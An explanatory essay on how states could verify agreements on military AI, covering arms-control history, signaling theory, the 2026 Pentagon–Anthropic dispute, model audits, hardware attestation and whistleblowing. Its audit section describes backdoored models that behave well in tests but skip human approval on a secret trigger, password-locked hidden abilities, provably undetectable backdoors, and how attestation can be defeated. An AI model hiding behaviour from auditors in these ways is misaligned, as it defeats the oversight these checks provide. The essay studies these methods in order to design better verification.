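The INF Treaty shows that the trade-off between verification and secrecy can ease. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. The later plan, under which inspectors watched the gate of a single plant, revealed far less. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, not real military secrets. The trade-off therefore eased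 partly because Soviet leaders judged the risk differently, a change that better engineering could not have produced.

Coe and Vaynman also consider having a third party carry out inspections and report only whether a state is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, and the chemical weapons inspectorate works somewhat like this. But the checking state has to trust the third party to report violations, and the inspected state has to trust it to keep spies out. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but this did not reassure Saddam.

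The theory has a weakness as a general account of history. The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's chosen cases make up almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of it. Governments have other reasons to reject limits, including the hope of winning the race.

### How often states accept verification

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight each contains. They used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre and defined four levels:

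- verified compliance, in which an independent body has access and can confirm what states say;
- demonstrated compliance, in which states report on themselves and nobody checks;
- consultation, in which states can raise concerns but have no binding way to resolve them;
- no oversight.

The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements (about 50), has no oversight. A heading in the article mistakenly says 40 percent of all regulated *weapons*, but the text applies the percentage to agreements, and the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) also describes the database as a collection of agreements. The difference matters because one agreement can cover a whole class of weapons worldwide, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, or a few warships on the Great Lakes, as an Anglo-American agreement of 1817 did.

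States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The decline is probably real, although the "independent" category is looser than its definition suggests. Wan and colleagues include the INF, START and SALT treaties under "independent inspection", but the rivals inspected each other under INF and START, and SALT I had no inspectors.

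New START was one of the two verified agreements of the 2010s. Its inspections stopped when the pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). The treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in the summer. In November Trump, Xi and Putin pledged in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The United States and China would therefore be trying to verify claims about AI while the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, no longer inspect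 each other's missiles.

Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust when both sides feel vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman hold nearly the opposite view, that with sufficient monitoring "there is no need for trust." The INF Treaty partly supports both views. The two governments plainly did not trust each other about missiles, since they argued over 20 centimeters. But Soviet leaders had to believe that Washington would not turn the inspections into a serious military advantage, which they had not believed a few years earlier.

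### Dual-use technology and the case of software

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give two reasons why the trade-off is so much worse for some technologies than for others. A technology may be hard to *distinguish*, meaning that its military and civilian versions look alike, so inspectors have to look more closely to find a violation. It may also be highly *integrated*, meaning that armed forces and businesses use it for many purposes, so a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement. They applied these two measures to 24 weapons technologies.

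| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements, some with inspections | Warships: agreements that states check from outside |
| **Military version hard to recognize** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right cell a "dead zone." The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can end up in this cell. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite could either repair or wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle. To prove the shuttle harmless, the United States would have had to open up a program that held many other secrets. Three rounds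 of talks on a ban failed.

The two theories differ over why SALT I succeeded after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe add that the missiles had become easier to recognize, because the Soviet Union had moved them into silos while its space rockets stayed on launch pads. If better satellites made the difference, technical research might make AI agreements possible too. If the missiles also had to become easier to recognize, governments might have to build military AI that outsiders can tell apart from civilian AI, and they have little reason to do so.

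Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone and that this will obstruct controls on its military uses. The prediction is a sensible extrapolation, but their data do not test it directly, because they excluded technologies that only enhance other weapons, and much military AI is of that kind.

The need for reliable detection in Coe and Vaynman's argument certainly applies to software, and is probably greater there. They expect monitoring to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce, possible to deploy at many sites and similar to civilian goods, all of which are true of software. An engineer can also change a program after the inspectors leave. The danger of exposure applies too, and an inspector who copied an AI model would have the capability itself, which studying an SS-25 missile could not provide.

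The premise that better detection means more exposure is less certain. Harack and colleagues observe that a method that proved compliance and revealed nothing else might face no trade-off. The imaging machine at Votkinsk came close, since it measured a missile without showing how the missile worked. Software might come closer still, because a computer can examine a secret file and report only "yes" or "no." But both governments would have to trust the computer and agree on a question whose answer would be meaningful.

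That agreement may be the harder part. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that each side's experts can confirm for themselves. No equivalent measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm, and research into models' internal workings has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. In the sampling formula, *d* may be close to zero for a well-hidden flaw.

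Software has one advantage for sampling. If a thousand drones run exactly the same program, either all of them contain the forbidden function or none do, so an inspector who could recognize the function would need to examine only one drone. But it is hard to show that the other 999 run the same program.

The hardest thing to verify about software is that it no longer exists. Two governments could watch each other cut up missiles and know that those missiles were gone, but no government can prove that it has deleted a model, because a copy might survive on a hidden disk. Tracking scarce inputs helps with the largest models, since training them takes many specialized chips, which inspectors can count. It helps much less with a small targeting program that runs on a drone's own processor.

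Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing these problems should regulate what others do with a technology instead of who possesses it. The draft rule that an officer must approve each target follows this approach. They acknowledge the drawback that the other side can respond only after the damage is done. If a state plans to break the rule on the first day of a major war, as Southland does, its adversary would first see evidence of the violation when the missiles arrived.

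## Self-reports and costly commitments

When a government lets no inspectors in, other governments have to start from its *self-reports*, which are its own unconfirmed accounts of its compliance. States that endorse the Political Declaration on military AI promise such reports. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, self-reporting could serve as a first step while engineers develop stronger methods, but it does not replace outside oversight.

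Self-reports are weak evidence because violators write them too. Suppose that 99 in 100 honest states report that they comply, and that 95 in 100 violators do the same. (These rates and the numbers in the worked examples below are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, so a checking state that was 50 percent confident of compliance should be about 51 percent confident after one report. Ten yearly reports would raise its confidence to 60 percent if the reports were independent. But a state that lied in the first year will usually repeat the lie, so the later reports add almost no evidence.

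With the same numbers, a missing report would matter more than a filed one. If 1 in 100 honest states fails to report, compared with 5 in 100 violators, a missing report should lower the checking state's confidence that the other state is honest from 50 percent to about 17 percent. This holds only if honest states nearly always report, and in practice many don't.

### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make, does not bind the speaker, and cannot be checked by the listener. Such statements can still carry information. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, credits Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel with showing that the speaker can communicate more precisely when the two sides' interests are closer.

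A simple version of their model shows why. Two allies plan to fly drones over the same troops. The first knows how well its drones recognize friendly vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second considers every score equally likely, and will rely on the drones exactly as much as it believes their score warrants. The first wants its partner to rely on them slightly more than the score warrants, by an amount *b*, perhaps because it hopes to sell the drones. It does not want much more reliance, because its partner's soldiers would die.

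If *b* is 0.1, the first ally can credibly use two grades, "poor" and "good", with the line between them at ½ − 2*b*, or 0.3. Suppose its drones score 0.2, so it wants a reliance of 0.3. If it reports "poor", its partner assumes the average score for that grade, 0.15. If it reports "good", its partner assumes 0.65. Because 0.15 is closer to 0.3, it tells the truth. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero, every state reports "good", and its partner learns nothing from the report. An adversary that wants as much trust as it can get has a *b* well above 0.25.

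Statements that take no resources to make can also be informative if making them is risky. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) argues that threats convey information because a state that makes one risks changing how its rival sees its intentions, and only a sufficiently resolved state will take that risk. Reassurance mostly lacks this risk. For example, a state risks little by persuading its rival that officers approve every drone strike, whether or not the statement is true.

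The most practical way to improve a self-report is to make it specific enough for others to catch a lie. "We keep humans in control" is so vague that it can hardly be wrong. But a satellite photograph or a defector's account could contradict a list of every unit with armed drones and every post whose holder may approve a strike. If other governments would expose 40 percent of false lists, a violator has only a 57 percent chance of filing a list that nobody contradicts (0.95 × 0.6). An honest state's chance is still 99 percent, assuming no false alarms. An honest state is therefore about 1.7 times as likely as a violator to file an uncontradicted list, so seeing one raises the probability that a state is honest from 50 percent to 63 percent.

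### Fifty years of the Biological Weapons Convention

The longest test of self-reporting in arms control comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has 189 members but no inspection body. Its permanent staff is a support unit that a 2022 conference agreed to enlarge from three people to four, according to the Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). In 1986 the members agreed to exchange yearly declarations, which now cover laboratories, biodefense programs, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons work.

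Participation is rising, but many members still don't file. CBW Events (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023, the first total above 100, and 113 in 2024, about 60 percent of the membership. By 12 September 2025, 108 members had filed for that year. Most of the members that don't file are surely not hiding weapons, so a missing declaration is much weaker evidence here than in the example above. The declarations also receive little scrutiny. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) lists doubts about whether they are complete and accurate, a shortage of analysis, and restricted access to many of them.

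The Soviet Union filed from the first round in 1987, when most members filed nothing, but it left out its offensive program. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of the program at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty. The program grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, and by 1990 it had tested 13 agents. The director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders about the program as many as 15 times. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program and repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, under American pressure.

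So in those early years, filing a declaration was not evidence of honesty. The declarations might have helped a little after the defection, because analysts could compare the defector's account with what Moscow had listed, but the important evidence came from the defector.

A true self-report can also fail. The United States announced in November 1969 that it was ending its own offensive program, and it did. Yet until mid-1971 American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret program continued. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Still, a Soviet analyst who trusted a secret source over a public announcement, which is usually sensible, would have wrongly concluded that the American program continued.

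From 1995, governments tried to add verification by negotiating a protocol with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the talks collapsed. In a statement quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), the United States argued that the draft would not improve verification and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". Both complaints can be true, since a visitor to a vaccine plant can learn commercial secrets without learning whether the same tanks held anthrax the month before.

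Wan and colleagues expect military AI to follow the same path if states' reporting stays voluntary and unverified. They add that the powers that blocked the protocol are now resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Some states already write legal reviews of new weapons, and a review of an AI weapon would contain answers to many questions about it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. China is a party. The United States is not, but the Pentagon's own rules require such reviews.

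A serious review of an autonomous drone would cover its intended targets, its test results and the role of its operator. Member states have no duty to publish any of this, and few do. Only a small minority are even known to have a standing review procedure. Secrecy is understandable, because an enemy who learned when a weapon fails could use that knowledge to defeat it.

A state could publish its review procedure without that risk, including who conducts the review, at what stage, and whether the reviewer can stop a purchase. This would show other governments where to look, but a violator could publish an equally good procedure. The number of weapons that reviewers had rejected or sent back would be more informative, particularly if the state named one that it had visibly canceled, because a government could otherwise invent the number.

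### Four kinds of costly signal

A *costly signal* is an act that costs more for a state that plans to break its word than for a sincere one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders *tie their hands* when they create a cost they will suffer later if they don't follow through, such as voters' anger. They *sink costs* when they incur them at the start, for instance by mobilizing troops. *Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) applies both to AI, along with *installment costs*, which the state continues to bear in the future, and *reducible costs*, which it bears at the start but can offset through its later conduct.

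A gesture can be costly without showing that a state is sincere. Suppose that winning a rival's trust is worth 10 units to a sincere state, which wants a calmer border, and 15 to an insincere one, which also hopes to surprise the rival. If both states must give up the same amount to make a gesture, the insincere state will make any gesture that the sincere one would. The gesture separates them only if the sincere state gives up less than 10 units and the insincere one more than 15. Costly gestures more easily separate serious threats from bluffs, because the state that cares most about a dispute usually has the most to gain by proving it.

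CSET's examples of tied hands are policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI models. These would be harder on an insincere state than on a sincere one only if the audience could discover a breach and cared about it. Voters notice a lost war, but they seldom learn whether an officer had time to consider a target. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose 1950s version included making it impossible to back down. The equivalent for AI would be a drone whose hardware cannot fire without an approval signal. Using such drones would severely handicap Southland, the imaginary state that plans to drop human approval on the first day of a major war. The rival would still have to confirm how the drone works.

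Sunk costs, such as testing facilities or a licensing system for algorithms, are much less useful for this purpose. Southland needs a test range at least as much as a sincere state does, because its drones will have to fight unsupervised. A large testing budget is decent evidence that a state wants weapons that work, which is one of the principles in the Political Declaration, but it is almost no evidence about whether humans will control them.

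Installment costs, which a state keeps paying over time, look more promising. CSET's examples are sustained verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centers. The repeated risk of exposure matters more than the money. If each yearly check has a 10 percent chance of catching a violator, ten independent checks have a 65 percent chance, while a sincere state pays only for the administration. Withdrawing from the checks would also be public. Chip accounting would still miss small AI programs that run on drones.

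CSET suggests investment in more interpretable models, meaning models whose workings people can follow, as a reducible cost. An army that keeps officers in charge recovers some of this money each time an explanation helps an officer reject a wrong target. An army that plans to remove the officers recovers less, though its engineers would still use the explanations to find faults. The difference in the amount recovered is real but probably small.

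### The Pentagon and Anthropic

CSET also points out that some signals are unintentional. In 2026, for example, foreign governments could learn something about American commitments from a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers.

The AI company Anthropic began supplying its Claude models to American defense and intelligence agencies in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude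 could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use emergency production powers to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two laws.

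On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The rulings conflict most clearly on motive. They are easier to reconcile on the statutes, because the appeals court read the second law as covering manipulation of a product even by a supplier with good intentions.

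The judges also stressed different technical facts. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The appeals court replied in effect that the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic shapes through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

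On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) listed the case as still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

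In the government's view, the dispute was about who decides, not about human control. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had publicly denied any intention of removing humans from targeting decisions or conducting mass surveillance. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that an army cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

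The company's reading is less reassuring. If the Pentagon did not intend to do either thing, a promise not to do them should have barely constrained it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's final compromise came with legal language that would let it disregard the safeguards "at will".

A foreign observer should probably move a little toward the company's reading. Suppose 95 in 100 governments that wanted fully autonomous weapons would refuse such a clause, and 70 in 100 that meant to keep humans in charge would also refuse it, because they would not accept limits from a contractor. An observer who began with a 50 percent estimate that the government meant to keep humans in charge would then lower it to about 42 percent after the refusal. The size of the shift depends almost entirely on the 70, and the government is essentially arguing that this number should be higher.

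The Pentagon's acceptance of the limits would not have proved much either. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used its model. A government that meant to break the clause would have had little more to lose by signing it than one that meant to keep it.

The government did give up something useful by refusing, since Hegseth himself had said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". This is fairly good evidence that the administration values freedom from suppliers' limits, but it doesn't show what the administration will do with that freedom. The loss was also smaller than the public quarrel suggested. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close", and by April officials were discussing work with a newer Anthropic model.

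Under "any lawful use," the remaining limits are legal ones. No American statute specifically prohibits weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The main rule is a Pentagon directive that Trump has ordered the department to replace, so the new version will be better evidence about American policy than either court's ruling.

The case also changed what other governments can infer from a contractor's silence. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Before 2026, silence from a supplier working with the Pentagon was slight evidence that it had seen nothing objectionable. Now it could equally reflect the supplier's fear of losing its business.

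### Offices inside the Pentagon

A government's own watchdogs are a kind of installment cost, because it has to fund them every year and tolerate what they find. Two American watchdogs have weakened since 2025. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Hegseth said the cuts would remove duplication and save money.

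Two months earlier, American newspapers had reported that the Pentagon planned to close the offices that work on preventing civilian harm, including a center that Congress had written into law. Such laws let a legislature constrain a government, because a defense secretary can leave an office understaffed but needs Congress to abolish it.

These cuts are stronger evidence about testing and care for civilians than about human control, since neither office approves strikes. The cuts should lower an observer's confidence somewhat. A sincere government might cut an office it considered wasteful, but a state that planned to field unreliable AI weapons would have more reason to weaken its independent testers.

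### Signals from closed political systems

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev discusses the argument that democratic leaders have an advantage in signaling because their politics are open to view. For military AI, any advantage from voters' anger is probably small, since voters rarely learn of a breach. Openness matters more because it lets evidence become public. The Anthropic case put private emails and a Pentagon memorandum into the public record, and the government had not written them to impress Beijing. A Chinese company that objected to its army's terms could hardly sue in public, so the silence of Chinese AI companies has almost no value as evidence.

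China's regular self-reports do not substitute for outside verification. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has filed its biological weapons declarations every year since 1989, a better record than most members have, but the Soviet Union also filed regularly. China has also taken a step that fits CSET's description of a sunk cost. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer certain generative AI services to the public to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments. But these rules do not cover the army's own systems, and a government that wanted to control public speech would have imposed them anyway.

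Slantchev's argument is more useful for closed states. He argues that military actions both sink costs and tie hands, and leaders of any kind of government can take them. China, for example, has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. This arrangement would have hindered a state that planned to strike first much more than a sincere one, because the first state would have had to move its warheads to the missiles in view of foreign satellites. The signal has weakened in recent years as China has built about 300 new missile silos and, by American estimates, begun to load some of them.

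An army could do something similar with AI by buying only drones that need a remote crew and training enough officers to approve every strike in a large war. Foreign intelligence agencies could observe some of this, and Southland would regard much of it as waste. The comparison with warheads is imperfect because crews have to drive a warhead to its missile, while a technician can remove a drone's approval step with a software update that satellites can't detect.

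## Audits of AI models and data centres

An *audit* is an examination of a system, its records or its makers by someone other than its operator. An auditor with access to a drone's software might detect that a technician had deleted its approval step, which satellite images cannot show. How much an audit can prove depends mainly on what the operator lets the auditor examine.

### Queries, files and people

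| Access | What the auditor can do | Claims it can support | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and read outputs | The system can do a certain thing, or broke a certain rule | Show a different model, or hide behavior behind a trigger |
| Weights and training records | Search the model's internals, retrain it, repeat parts of its training | This model came from this data and code | Plant a backdoor, or leave a second model off the list |
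| Staff and sites | Interview people, count chips, inspect rooms | Staff followed the procedure, and know of no secret project | Tell few people, or build elsewhere |

*Weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds.

An auditor who can only send queries can prove a violation with one forbidden output, but cannot prove that there is none. Harack and colleagues therefore treat such tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and worry in particular about models that hide an ability until someone enters a password. Suppose Southland, the imaginary state that plans to drop human approval on the first day of a major war, trains a targeting model that requests approval in every test but skips it when the input contains a code of twenty random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such codes, and an auditor who tried a million a second would test about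 3 × 10¹³ in a year. Southland's model would pass as easily as an honest state's, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 on this question.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries give auditors little basis for generalizing from the inputs they tried to the ones they didn't. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model toward a forbidden output, and can retrain the model slightly to bring out hidden abilities. But Harack and colleagues warn that retraining may fail against a well-made password lock, because the model may show no trace of the hidden ability for the auditor to amplify.

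Training records can support claims about how a model was trained. A full record includes the data, the settings, and snapshots of the weights taken at intervals. An auditor can pick two consecutive snapshots at random, repeat the training between them, and check whether the result matches the later snapshot, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. This could show that a model never trained on a set of files about nerve agents, for example, but not what anyone did with the model later.

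### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger, like Southland's code, that changes a model's behavior. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under certain assumptions, a backdoor can be planted that no practical inspection will find. They described two main ways to do this.

One kind of backdoor works on any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, and auditors who can only send queries can't detect it. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model changes its answer whenever one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find such an input by querying. Someone who read the model's code might well notice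 the check.

The other construction stays hidden even from an auditor who inspects all the weights and training data, but it covers only some simple kinds of model. These models start from a large set of random numbers and then learn on top of them. A dishonest trainer draws the numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, and does everything else honestly. Anyone who knows the pattern can then get the answer they want by altering an input very slightly. An auditor could tell the two distributions apart only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

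The proof does not cover today's large language models, and it assumes that the trainer alone chooses the random numbers. A possible defense is for each state to commit to a secret random number before both reveal them, and for the trainer to have to start from the sum. Harack and colleagues similarly want a training plan to specify a verifiable source of randomness. This would keep Southland from planting its trigger through its choice of random numbers, but it could still try to do so with doctored training data. The proof is therefore a reason to audit how a state made a model, as well as the finished file.

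### The software update problem

An audit that finds no fault covers only the version of the system that was examined. The *software update problem* is that the owner can change the system afterwards without leaving a visible trace. The owner can alter what the model does without changing its weights, by giving it new standing instructions or running it inside a different program.

Honest states also need to repair faults, so a ban on changes would be a poor solution. Dong concludes that verification has to be continuous rather than a one-off certificate. In practice, the claiming state would submit each new version for testing before using it, and the checking state would need a way to confirm which version was running.

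*Attestation* is technical proof, usually cryptographic, of which software or model a machine is running. It relies on a *hash*, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A typical attestation works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
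2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads.
3. The checking state sends a new random number, and the chip uses its secret key to sign the number together with the hash. The number prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old answer.
4. The checking state verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the version that passed the audit.

Some advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have attestation features. A correct attestation identifies the software on one machine, but it does not show that the software is safe and provides no information about machines that the verifying state has never contacted.

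The main weakness of attestation is that the state making the claim usually owns the chip. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the secret key. With the key, a state could run one model and attest to another. Harack and colleagues argue that a competent state with unrestricted physical access can undermine every form of control built into hardware. Attestation between rivals therefore also needs cameras, inspectors or casings that destroy the key if opened.

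The cryptography behind attestation may be vulnerable too. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards. They did not name the algorithms, so the effect on attestation is uncertain.

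If the signature method in current chips is among those affected, a state that knew how to exploit the weakness could forge an attestation without opening the chip. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Replacing keys built into chips could take longer, because some owners might have to buy new chips. Until the chips use unaffected methods, China has more reason to doubt an American attestation than the United States has to doubt a Chinese one, because the US government knows what the weaknesses are and the Chinese government may not, unless Chinese researchers have made the same discovery.

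### A check that reveals only "pass" or "fail"

Harack and colleagues combine these tools in a procedure meant to ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. Suppose Northland, the sincere imaginary state, claims that one of its data centers has run only models that passed an agreed test.

1. **Preparation.** The two governments turn the rule into a test that a computer can run. Inspectors from both countries examine the hardware in Northland's data center and install continuous monitoring.
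2. **Commitment.** Northland hashes its models, code and data, adding a long random number to each file first, and gives the hashes to the checking state. The random numbers stop the checking state from guessing a file's contents and testing the guess. Northland can no longer substitute a different file without changing the hash.
3. **Recording.** While the data center operates, its chips, or separate devices on its network cables, produce hashes of what actually ran.
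4. **Comparison.** Northland sends the real files, in encrypted form, to a second data center that both states have inspected and jointly control, preferably in a neutral country. Computers there hash the files again. If Northland has sent the wrong model, the hashes will not match.
5. **Testing.** The neutral facility runs the agreed tests and repeats a random sample of the recorded work to see whether it gives the same results.
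6. **Release.** Both governments learn only whether Northland passed, and the facility erases its copies.

The sampling in step 5 takes little compute. If one recorded job in 1,000 broke the rule, repeating 3,000 random jobs would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation, whether the data center had run a hundred thousand jobs or a hundred million. By comparison, American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk could open only eight canisters a year.

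Northland can also delay the later steps. The hashes bind it from the day it hands them over, so it could keep the files at home until they were less sensitive. But the checking state might then discover a lie only years later.

Enough one-word answers can leak a secret, since twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among about a million. A single answer may also reveal too much. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a military model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern. From the result, the checking state would learn whether its own vehicles could hide from the model.

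### Who checks the checking equipment?

Northland will therefore want to inspect the tests before they run, but if it sees every question, it can train a model to pass. Harack and colleagues suggest several partial remedies, though they do not claim to have solved the problem. Northland could read the testing program but not the secret questions, experts from neutral countries could read the questions, and both sides could develop public tests to detect whether a private test has a hidden purpose. Northland could also refuse a test, although refusing a plainly harmless one would count against it.

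Human assessors could handle cases that an automatic test cannot settle, but nobody can erase their memory of what they saw. Harack and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which assessors live for years in isolated buildings and send out one-bit verdicts, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. They consider this unworkable in most situations.

The hardware poses a similar problem. Engineers cannot verify the whole structure of a leading AI chip without destroying it, and its designers guard their secrets, so either China would have to trust American chips or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones. Harack and colleagues prefer to put the checking functions in simpler devices outside the AI chips, which both states could make together on older production lines.

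The two states could then destroy some of the devices to inspect them. Suppose they order 200, and one state has secretly altered 10. If inspectors cut open 50 at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered device. The method fails if the inspectors would not recognize the alteration, or if someone can tamper with the remaining 150 after installation.

The neutral facility is the least certain part of the plan. It would hold some of the most valuable files in the world, and each state would have to watch it closely without being able to steal from it. Harack and colleagues note that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and they call the facility's feasibility a major crux for the whole field. Either government might insist on the power to destroy all the memory there if the host country tried to seize the facility.

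### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees can reveal things that no file contains, such as a second model or an order to ignore the approval rule. But this evidence can come late. The defector who exposed the Soviet biological weapons program left fourteen years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect.

A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If only 20 know, the chance falls to 18 percent. A secret project in which AI agents wrote most of the code might need fewer people, which would make whistleblowing a weaker check. A state can also discourage reporting by punishing informers' families or choosing only its most loyal staff.

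Inspectors interview employees separately and look for contradictions. This works better for checking procedures than for checking code. Twenty officers who really approve targets should be able to describe the same screen and waiting time, and each should be able to describe the last proposal they rejected. A state could coach them, but a false story gets harder to keep consistent as it gets longer.

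Researchers disagree about how much to rely on such testimony. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective for many kinds of claim. Harack and colleagues think they are quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement alone. The second view seems safer for a closed state with a small secret project, but Scher and Thiergart's optimism is more reasonable for a large program in a country with independent courts and newspapers.

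### How ready the methods are

The most detailed overview of how the methods fit together is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They propose six largely independent layers:

- security features inside AI chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use;
- whistleblower programs;
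- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for each other's failures. But they say it is unclear how effective the three personnel layers would be, and they expect states to be able to get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The six layers are therefore still a plan for what states could build.

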